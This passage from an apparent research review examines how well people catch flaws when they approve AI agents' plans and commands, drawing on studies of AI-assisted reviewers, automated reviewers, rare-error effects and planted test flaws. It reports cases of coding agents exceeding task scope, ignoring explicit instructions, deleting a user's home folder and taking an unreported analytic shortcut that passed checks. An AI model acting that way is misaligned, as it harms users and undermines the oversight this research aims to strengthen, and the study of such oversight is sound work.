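Good automatic suggestions therefore helped pilots, and bad ones may have misled them. The benefit in the second case was statistically significant, but the harm in the third is less certain, because a gap between one pilot in ten and four in ten could easily be chance. The two mistakes also had very different consequences. A few minutes' delay is worth accepting to avoid a storm, although one pilot who sketched in the third case went all the way around the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

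The pilots who accepted the poor suggestion gave it some thought first. Nine of the ten who received it automatically worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten who only sketched. Several drew the western route, rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence near the end, and then chose the eastern route without examining its weather as critically. One of them later told the researchers that he would have preferred the western route.

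Layton and colleagues start their explanation with what each version made pilots look at; they think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. Pilots had to zoom in on the map to draw the next leg of a route. In the first case, zooming in showed how close the direct route came to the storm, and pilots who sketched began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten who sketched stayed further from the storm than the computer's route did. Of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions, 18 took the computer's route, often after checking it only on the national map.

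Approving an agent's plan resembles the automatic version, since the user sees a finished proposal before having any ideas. Sketching is not very practical here, because it means doing the work the user wanted to hand over. An easier alternative might be to have users write down, before they see the plan, what must not go wrong. Someone clearing a shared drive might write "don't touch Harlow" and "don't lose files", then read the plan with those worries in mind. Layton and colleagues did not test anything like this, and the computer never offered the bad suggestion to their sketching pilots, so those pilots did not have to catch it.

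### Explaining the plan

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested whether explanations help people judge a plan. Participants played the operator of a fleet of different unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent offered two plans and recommended one. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels of explanation. In three of every eight, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the recommended plan wrong.

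In one experiment, participants made better choices when the agent explained more, and neither their workload nor their response times rose. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time. The experiment is one of the few in which people judged whole plans with known flaws and an aid improved their choices without measurable extra effort.

A related paper, *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), describes displays for soldiers working with a ground robot and for people managing a team of robotic vehicles. When the displays showed more about the agent, the teams performed better and people's trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) concludes that more transparency need not increase the operator's workload. It also found that adding the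 agent's uncertainty to the display did not increase trust further.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Fernandes and colleagues that a summary of an AI model's reasoning increased trust without helping people solve problems. The tasks may explain the difference. An operator who knows what the commander wants can check the agent's reasons against that, whereas a reader of a logic problem has nothing outside the problem to check the reasoning against. The operators also saw an alternative plan, so they could reject the recommendation without having to devise a better one. Most agents that ask for approval today show only one plan.

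### Showing users what the agent decided for them

Every request leaves some details unspecified, and agents fill them in without asking. Two studies from late 2026 tested displays that draw attention to these choices. Neither study planted errors, so neither can show whether the displays raise the share of errors that reviewers catch.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a side panel that researchers from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind built to give users something useful to do during the minutes they spend waiting for an agent. The panel includes a chat window that can't change the agent's work, a few ideas to explore, and a list headed "Decisions worth reviewing". If a user asks for an app to organise a shared meal, for instance, the list might include the agent's choice of formula for the number of dishes.

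Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half of them built small web tools and the other half made short videos.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (median, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of (median, 1 to 7) | 4 | 6 |
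| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Six participants described discovering an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One, who was building a game, said, "I realized maybe I want something else and I was able to intervene." These accounts suggest that a list of decisions can help users notice a problem early. But Pu and colleagues did not count how many unwanted decisions the agents made, so nobody knows how many went unnoticed, with or without the panel. They also did not measure how often the list made people worry about a choice that was fine.

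The median rating for mental demand doubled. Some of the extra effort went into thinking about the task, which participants welcomed. The rest went into working out what the suggestions meant and how they related to the agent's work. For example, a designer with no coding background saw decisions about an algorithm when she wanted to know where the agent had found a font. A useful list would therefore depend on who is reading it, since people differ in which decisions they want to review and which they deliberately leave to the agent.

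Many participants also paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main window. Users might concentrate on the listed decisions and overlook the rest, as with the automated code reviews that Tufano and colleagues tested. Testing this would require planting an unwanted decision that the list leaves out.

### Showing the results of other choices

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed people how the answer would have changed if the agent had made other choices. Their 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each looked at AI-generated answers to two research questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chances of winning a fight.

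Experts had already identified many defensible ways to analyse each dataset, with results ranging from negative to positive. Participants first gave an estimate. For one question, they then saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw either three or nine analyses side by side, with a grid showing the choices behind each. Finally, they gave a new estimate.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result:

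weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 50 and moves to 40 has given that result a weight of 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and 1 means adopting it. For people who saw several analyses, the researchers used the extreme result in the direction each person moved.

Seeing several analyses lowered the weight by 0.28 on average (credible interval 0.15 to 0.41). In the example, the person would stop at about 29 instead of 40. People also ended up closer to the middle of the range of results. They spent 138 seconds longer on the display and rated the task as somewhat more complex and harder to follow. Showing nine analyses instead of three made little further difference, so a small sample may be enough.

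This measures deference, and a lower weight isn't always better. No analysis was wrong, so participants had no error to catch. The single result was also always an extreme one, so moving away from it brought people closer to the middle. If the agent had reported a typical result, the extra analyses might have made people doubt an answer they had good reason to accept. Like an experiment without clean plans, this one can't show whether people judged better or only doubted more.

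Participants' answers about what they would do next are more informative for plan review. Only six of the 48 suggested a specific alternative method, and ten more said vaguely that they would try different variables or models. One wanted to try other approaches but added, "I'm not sure what exactly those would entail." People can't check whether the agent chose well if they can't think of the alternatives. This fits the farming trial, where experts mostly adopted whichever option their agent favoured.

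An agent could show alternatives like these before it acts. For the request about old project folders, it could state that 40 folders would move if "since 2023" means since the start of that year and 65 if it means since the end. The user would notice the ambiguity without having to think of it. But someone has to choose the alternatives. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took theirs from human experts, whereas an agent that has misunderstood a request may leave out the reading the user had in mind.

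### When the reviewer's assistant is wrong

Reviewers might also catch more errors with help from AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest test of this idea so far. It reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether claims about a culture were true, and whether a household robot should carry out a task. Most of the questions concerned finished answers, though the robot tasks are close to plan review.

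Three people judged every question under each of three conditions, and the researchers took the most common answer of the three:

- **No help.**
- **Three suggested answers.** Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a short reason for each, in random order.
- **Subtasks.** Google's model Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those and answer the rest.

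Overall, the help made little difference. People were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the suggested answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. Shi and colleagues also asked each AI model the same questions on its own. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people gave the right answer 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with Sonnet's suggestions.

A flat average can hide such a fall. Given 1,000 questions with the same proportions as in the study, Sonnet alone would get 653 right and 347 wrong.

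| | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People right with suggested answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |
| Change | +48 | −56 | −8 |

With suggestions, people gave 48 more correct answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, so the total hardly changed. But the losses matter more, because accepting everything Sonnet said would already get all 653 answers in the first column right. A human reviewer adds something only in the second column, where the number of corrections fell by 44%.

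The subtasks had a similar effect, although overall accuracy improved. People's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when Gemini was wrong, but rose by 11.5 percentage points when it was right. A company that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the subtasks helped, even though its reviewers had become worse at correcting the AI.

### Unsafe plans for a robot

In the robot tasks, people working without help correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% when they had suggested answers and 84.9% when they had subtasks. With help, they also wrongly rejected fewer safe plans. The help seems at least partly to have made people more willing to approve plans, though it may also have affected how well they could tell safe plans from unsafe ones.

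These comparisons are less reliable than they look from the number of judgements. The three conditions ran as separate studies, and there is no evidence that participants were randomly assigned to them. Only 11 people made all the unassisted judgements of the robot tasks, compared with 21 who saw suggested answers and 43 who worked through subtasks. A few unusually careful people among the 11 could account for much of the difference.

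The results also varied greatly with the kind of question. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. On factual questions that required a web search, the suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistants could not search the web, so their suggestions on those questions may have been much worse than what people could find themselves. Help also sometimes took extra time, which did not reliably lead to better answers.

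### Why people missed the better answer

When people saw three suggestions, they sometimes didn't choose the right answer even though it was one of them. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top-ranked suggestion was wrong but another was right. Among people who picked one of the suggestions, only 11% picked the right one on questions about deceptive messages, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. People could not see the ranking, so they were not just picking the top of a list. Perhaps the wrong answer came with the most convincing reason.

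The subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people. But on the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed Gemini's answers instead of contributing their own knowledge.

An assistant can pass on a misunderstanding to raters. In one example, a user had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to say which of two nearly identical replies the user preferred. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three raters without help chose that reply, as the user had. Both assistants objected that the question about the film was out of place, and all six raters who had their help chose the other reply. The film had presumably come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the assistants nor the raters could see. The objection was persuasive because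 it was reasonable given what they could see.

### AI critics and inserted bugs

An assistant can also look for errors instead of proposing answers. In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Nat McAleese trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. To create known errors, they had people insert subtle bugs into the finished code and describe them.

People who had the critic's help wrote better reviews than people working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did by itself. But according to Shi and colleagues' summary of the result, people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. The human reviewers filtered out some of its false alarms but didn't add many bugs that it had missed.

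The two studies measured different things, so their findings on whether AI help works don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's researchers measured how many known errors the reviews found overall. Shi and colleagues looked separately at the cases that the AI got wrong, and an aid can easily improve the overall figure while making reviewers do worse on those cases.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how good the assistant is. Suppose people catch 60% of flawed plans without help and always accept a flaw the assistant points out. Suppose also that when the assistant finds nothing, they become 44% less likely to catch a flaw themselves, the same relative fall as in the experiment with suggested answers. They would then catch about 34% of the flaws the assistant misses.

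| Share of flaws the assistant finds | Caught if people stay as alert as before | Caught if they become less alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 47% |
| 40% | 76% | 60% |
| 80% | 92% | 87% |

On these assumptions, an assistant that finds fewer than about 40% of flaws leaves people worse off than having no assistant. One that finds 80% is well worth having, even if people check less carefully because of it. The table is optimistic because the flaws the assistant misses are probably harder than average for people too. It also leaves out false alarms, which a poor assistant could produce in large numbers.

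A second AI model may make many of the same mistakes as the first. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the mistakes of Sonnet and Gemini were more strongly correlated (0.60) than those of people and a model (0.41). An independent human reviewer can therefore catch errors that an AI critic misses, even if the critic is more accurate on average.

### Asking people only about doubtful cases

Software could send people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI, instead of helping them review everything. In principle, always choosing whichever of Sonnet and the unassisted people was right would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

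In practice, Shi and colleagues could not find a reliable way to choose. They tried 260 combinations of question type, confidence measure and form of help, with several rules for each. Even when they picked the best rule for every combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Human review would clearly have been valuable for the household robot. On tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People were also more cautious than necessary, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted, while Sonnet refused one safe task that people rightly accepted. But in 39 unsafe cases, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked. The rule they were testing treated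 agreement as confidence and broke ties in the AI's favour, so it discarded the human verdict even though people had the right answer.

An agent that asks for approval only when it is unsure would not have asked about those 39 tasks. A rule based on consequences, such as always asking before a deletion or a payment, does not depend on the AI recognising its own mistakes. But it would interrupt people more often, and they would still have to notice the problem when asked.

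### Giving evidence without a verdict

Shi and colleagues suggest keeping people's judgement independent by asking for their opinion before showing them any advice, or by giving them evidence without a conclusion. They cite an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the AI's verdict. The consequence screen that Hossain and colleagues tested also left the verdict to reviewers.

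For the plan to clear the shared drive, an assistant that gives a verdict might write "This plan matches your request." If it has overlooked the exception for Harlow, the user has been told not to worry. An assistant that gives evidence could put each part of the request beside the step that deals with it:

| Part of the request | Step in the plan |
|---|---|
| Move folders that nobody has opened since 2023 | Steps 1 and 2 |
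| Leave Harlow where it is | None found |

The blank makes the omission visible, and the user can check it in seconds. This should work well for dropped constraints, because the request mentions them. It would not reveal a missing check between copying and deleting, which the request doesn't mention. The assistant could also fill in the second row wrongly, as happened with the ticks in Magentic-UI's display, which followed the agent's own account of its work.

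An experiment could compare these aids by giving four groups the same plans, some flawed and some clean. One group would review the plans without help, another would see the assistant's verdict, a third would see the table of evidence, and a fourth would write down their own verdict before seeing the assistant's. The assistant should miss the flaw in half of the flawed plans and report a nonexistent flaw in some of the clean ones. The researchers could then report separate catch rates for the flaws the assistant found and the ones it missed, along with false alarms and review time.

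## Do catch rates from experiments carry over to everyday use?

For routine permission requests, people probably catch far fewer errors in daily work than in experiments that tell them to look for errors. The best evidence is a 2026 test by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command during a coding session and 13.6% refused it. It is unknown whether the same is true of whole plans. Users reject plans much more often than single actions, but no known experiment has planted flaws in plans people were using for their own work.

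### Why the figures could be too high or too low

Participants in an experiment usually know they are there to judge, and the code reviewers studied by Braz and colleagues caught far more flaws when they knew what to look for. Often about half of the items in an experiment contain flaws, so a participant who finds one early has good reason to expect more.

Experiments also often give users less to read than real work does. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a team of five AI agents which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer. Few users would read that much to check two city names.

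Other differences could make catch rates lower in experiments than in everyday use. Participants work from somebody else's request and suffer no harm if they approve a bad plan, whereas users could lose their files. Participants may also be unfamiliar with the material, as they were in *Plan-Then-Execute*, while an accountant who checks an agent's plan for closing the monthly accounts knows what the steps should be.

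No known study has measured how these influences combine when people review plans. However, psychologists have closely studied one of them, the rarity of errors, in other kinds of work.

### People miss rare targets more often

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

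Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms with known results, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of cancer in such screening at three or four cases per 1,000 women. According to a news report on the study, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic. In a separate session with many more cancers, radiologists missed 12% of the same ones. They presumably knew that this session was a test, which may explain part of the improvement.

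Rarity could lead to misses in several ways. People may get so used to answering "nothing there" that they answer before they have finished looking. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, this explanation is right in some circumstances. Attention may also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

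No known study has tested the prevalence effect with plans. Habitual clicking and wandering attention seem just as likely when people review plans, but the tasks are different. Someone searching an image for a tool knows what it looks like and only has to spot it, while someone reading a plan has to work out whether a sensible sentence is wrong. A user who reads three plans a day may also never develop the habits of someone who looks at hundreds of images in a session.

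A direct test would require many reviews. To collect 200 verdicts on flawed plans, experimenters need 400 reviews if half of the plans are flawed, but 10,000 if only 2% are.

### One objection in nine

When flawed plans are rare, objections are also less likely to be right, even if reviewers stay equally alert. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 plans and 2% are flawed, close to the 2.5% rate for GPT-5-mini in He and colleagues' study. A reviewer who catches 60% of flawed plans and objects to 10% of clean ones would object to 12 of the 20 flawed plans and 98 of the 980 clean ones. Only 12 of the 110 objections, or about one in nine, would be right.

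| 1,000 plans | Flawed plans caught | Flawed plans approved | Clean plans questioned | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half are flawed, as in many experiments | 300 | 200 | 50 | 86% |
| 2% are flawed | 12 | 8 | 98 | 11% |
| 2% are flawed, and the reviewer objects less readily | 6 | 14 | 20 | 23% |

In the last row, the reviewer has grown tired of needless objections and questions only 2% of clean plans. If the reviewer's ability to tell flawed plans from clean ones (d′) stays at about 1.5, signal detection theory predicts that the catch rate will fall to 30%. The catch rate can therefore halve between an experiment and everyday use even if the reviewer remains just as skilled.

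This change may be sensible if objecting takes a lot of effort and the flaws are minor, but it is dangerous if one of the 14 approved plans deletes a company's records.

### Dangerous commands in a game and in a working session

Two tests from 2026 used similar material under very different conditions. Both concerned single commands from a coding agent, not plans.

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on an online game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. The data cover more than 40,000 rounds and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, such as reading a file of passwords, and players knew their task was to find them.

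The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved every command.

Anthropic's testers had much less reason to be suspicious. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The change affected only what testers saw, so approving the request did no harm.

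Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command. The AI reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Habit or fatigue could explain the drop. But Anthropic does not state whether it chose the timing at random, and people who got through that many requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

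The 13.6% may underestimate how often users would refuse dangerous commands in their own projects. Some testers may have recognised the danger but approved the command anyway, because the environment was built for the study and they had no work of their own at risk. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands. It also published the figures to support its decision to make auto mode the default.

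Still, the difference from the game is very large. The rarity of threats can't explain all of it, because the players also knew what to look for and saw different commands. But users at work resemble Anthropic's testers more than Wauters's players, because they have few threats to find and another job to do.

### Planting flaws during real work

Airports offer a model for measuring catch rates on the job. Software called threat image projection adds an image of a fictional gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports the threat or lets the bag pass, the software shows a message saying that it was a test and whether they caught it. The airport learns how many fictional threats its staff catch at their normal pace, and the staff get practice with objects they would otherwise almost never see.

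An agent could do something similar with plans. For example, the software could remove the exception for Harlow from the plan for clearing the shared drive before showing it to the user. If the user approved the plan, the software would reveal the change and restore the exception before the agent began.

Planting errors in plans is harder than planting weapons in X-ray images. A picture of a knife can be added to almost any bag, but a plan can drop a constraint only if the user's request included one. An AI model would probably have to write each flaw, and users could reasonably dispute whether some of them are flaws. Users might also come to resent an assistant that deliberately misleads them, or dismiss a real error as another test.

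Planting errors also changes the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. If 2% of plans already contain errors and the experiment adds errors to another 5%, users encounter flawed plans 3.5 times as often. That may make them more alert, which is good for safety, but their catch rate will then no longer show how well they would catch errors without the experiment.

Research on visual search suggests that tests with planted errors can help people catch real ones, within limits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to make people better at finding rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. Only one attempt worked. It added bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, so the improvement may partly reflect a greater willingness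 to report targets.

The 2026 study *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planting targets and giving feedback reduced misses, but the benefit carried over only partly to kinds of target that had not been planted. If the same is true of plans, testing users with unwanted deletions might do little to help them notice an unwanted payment. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted test images raised the catch rate no more than having two people screen each case did. Asking a colleague to read an important plan may be as useful as planting errors in it, and much simpler.

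### Do planted flaws resemble the ones agents make?

A catch rate for planted flaws is a good guide to everyday use only if agents make mistakes like the planted ones. *Agent Planning Benchmark* tested 12 models on writing complete plans for 1,109 tasks and used another AI model to classify the errors. A plan could contain several kinds of error. GPT-5 did best, getting 74.5% of its plans right.

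| Error in GPT-5's plans | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| Violated an instruction or constraint | 16.4% |
| Faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite or an impossible order | 6.3% |
| Invented facts or results | 3.8% |
| Left out a required sub-task | 2.9% |
| Misused a tool | 2.3% |
| Misunderstood the goal | 0.3% |

Violated constraints were by far the most common error, but experimenters have hardly tested whether users catch them in whole plans. None of the three flaws that Ghosh and colleagues planted broke an explicit restriction like the one about Harlow.

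Hidden assumptions may also deserve more attention. When a request lacked information the task required, GPT-5 identified the problem and declined 40% of the time. Otherwise it went ahead, so a reviewer would have had to notice its assumptions.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models make fewer mistakes. In *StepBench*, 92.1% of the plans that the newer GPT-5.6-sol wrote for everyday tasks had no error serious enough to prevent success. But its score was about 16 percentage points lower on instructions published in 2026, after adjustment for topic and length. The AI model that graded the plans disagreed with most human graders on 17.5% of a sample, so these rates are approximate.

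If 8% of everyday plans were flawed instead of 2%, about a third of the reviewer's objections in the earlier example would be right. The share of flawed plans also depends on how people set up the agent. *Agent Planning Benchmark* added irrelevant tools to a set of tasks, and GPT-5's share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%.

*StepBench* includes an example of a natural omission. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote a plan for turning ordinary flour into cake flour that had the cook sift the flour repeatedly but never add cornstarch, the ingredient the conversion depends on. The instructions look careful, and only someone who knows what cake flour is would notice the omission.

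Software engineers have asked the same question about artificial faults in programs. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), by Just, Jalali and colleagues, compared 357 real faults from five programs with artificial faults that software had created by making small changes to the code, such as replacing one arithmetic symbol with another. For 73% of the real faults, a test that exposed the fault also exposed artificial faults that the other tests had missed. Artificial faults were therefore a useful but incomplete substitute. However, the result concerns automated tests, and an artificial fault realistic enough to evaluate a test may still look odd to a human reader.

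Some errors appear only after the user has approved a plan. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. In one case, an agent tried to delete an unwanted file named `~`. A plan to delete that file would have been correct, but on many computers `~` also means the user's home folder, so the command deleted the whole folder.

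Other errors in the reports look much like the ones experimenters plant. Agents went beyond the scope of the task in 50 reports and failed to follow explicit instructions in 56. In 28 of those 56, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory during a long session.

### What a high approval rate leaves out

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. The company sees this as a sign that many people click without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone doesn't measure how many dangerous requests they miss.

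The approval rate alone doesn't determine the catch rate. Suppose that users see 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and approve 97%. The 30 they refuse could include all ten dangerous requests, for a catch rate of 100%, or none of them, for a catch rate of zero.

OpenAI's automated reviewer shows that a reviewer can approve nearly everything and still be discerning. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this reviewer, an AI model that decides whether a coding agent may act outside its restricted workspace. In a sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. It therefore approved about 99%, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users. But when the researchers tested it on invented cases in which an agent went too far, for example by deleting data irreversibly, it refused 90.3%. The researchers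 knew that those actions should be refused, whereas nobody knows which of the requests that Claude Code's users approved should have been.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. This is encouraging because it suggests that users don't approve every plan out of habit. But users also reject plans to ask for changes. They may have thought of a new requirement or preferred another good approach. If only 2% of plans were flawed, at least 37 of every 39 rejections would be of plans without a flaw. Users could therefore reject 39% of plans and still miss most of the real errors.

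Many permission requests also never reach the user. Among Claude Code's users, 62% have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Experiments usually show participants every flawed item, so a 60% catch rate in an experiment would mean much less than 60% protection for someone who has told the agent to stop asking.

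### Damage that users did and didn't notice

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, actions ran without individual approval, for example because the user had turned off the prompts. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information. One such prompt was a routine request to run a file called setup.py, which could contain any instructions.

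These cases show that users don't always review carefully, even when real files are at stake. A miss rate can't be calculated from them, because nobody reports the dangerous requests that users refused, and there is no count of all the requests that users approved.

In 83% of the reports that indicate when users noticed the harm, they noticed it immediately. The damage had already happened by then, so this doesn't mean that users would have caught 83% of the errors before approving them. The figure is probably also too high, since people rarely report harm they haven't noticed. In 8% of the reports the affected user never noticed, and we know about those cases mainly because security researchers described them.

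Anthropic has also compared harm in real sessions. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Some of the harmful actions may also have run under a standing permission, in which case the user would not have been asked to approve them.

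Errors that leave no visible damage are even harder to count. In fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed scientists testing coding agents in a computational biology laboratory. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them.

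That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result fell within the range the scientists had set as correct. They found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent reached its answer. A plan to average each fly separately would have been correct, and approving it would not have prevented the error.

In another analysis, the scientists had to match each fly's leg movements to video frames. Some programming languages number the first frame 0 and others number it 1. If an agent mixes the two, every label is off by one frame, but the program runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible. The scientists knew about this problem and could check for it. A user who didn't know about it would have no reason to report an error, so it would never enter a collection like the one by Zhong and colleagues.
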